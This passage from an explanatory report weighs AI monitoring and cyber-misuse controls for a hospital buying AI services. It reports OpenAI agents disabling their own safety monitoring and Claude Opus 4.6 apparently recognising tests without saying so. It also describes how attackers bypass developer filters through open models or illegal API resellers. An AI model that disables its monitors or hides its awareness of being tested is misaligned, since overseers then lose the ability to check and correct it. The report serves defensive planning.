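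Researchers are therefore trying to read the internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of that activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. The reconstruction can be accurate only if the description carries a lot of information. When Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without writing that it had, which an auditor who read only its answers and reasoning would have missed.

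The method rewards accurate reconstruction, which is not quite the same as a true description, so the researchers confirmed their findings in other ways. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in some of its working monitors, but according to Lindsey, the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also require access to the model's internals, so a hospital cannot run or check such a monitor and has to rely on the developer or on an evaluator with that access.

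Agents may also interfere with monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. A developer can reduce this risk without having to interpret what the model is thinking, by keeping the monitor outside the agent's permissions. The developer also needs to assign someone to notice when a monitor stops reporting, because an absence of alerts can mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that the monitor has stopped working.

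A figure such as 95 per cent therefore stops being valid when the model changes, as an audit finding does. A hospital's contract could require the supplier to measure it again for every new version and report any fall.

### Open models and resold access

Attackers can avoid many of these controls by getting access to models elsewhere. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (summarised in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using software designed for testing defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a developer's hosted models without permission.

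These two routes defeat different controls. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no account to close, and the developer can't see their requests or update a filter. The licence may forbid hacking, but that is unlikely to deter someone who is already committing a crime. With resold access, the requests still reach the developer's machines, where the filters and logs keep working, but the identity check fails because the account belongs to the reseller. If the developer closes that account, the reseller can open another, and the attacker's 20 attempts may be spread over 20 accounts that seem unrelated.

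Attackers who switch to other models also make misuse harder to measure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, so its reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do. If Anthropic finds less misuse after improving its filters, it cannot tell from its logs whether attackers gave up or moved to an open model.

Filters on the best hosted models still give defenders time, though perhaps not much. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released in late January 2026. On structured security tasks, it was competitive with the best American models then available, which had come out only about six to nine weeks earlier, but it was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*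 reports that the UK's AI Security Institute warned in June that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. A few months' delay helps if companies use it to repair their software.

The NCSC's account suggests many had not. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' tools made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Stricter filters on Fable 5 would therefore have done little to protect these victims. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that this may change if later tools do more to avoid detection.

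The useful safeguards against such attackers are on the victim's own systems, and the hospital's contracts can help put them in place. The NCSC warned that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected programming interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The triage integrator holds keys to the hospital's data and runs interfaces that the hospital cannot inspect. The hospital cannot bind attackers by contract, but it can require the integrator to replace old keys and repair known flaws within days, and it can send someone to test whether the integrator has done so.
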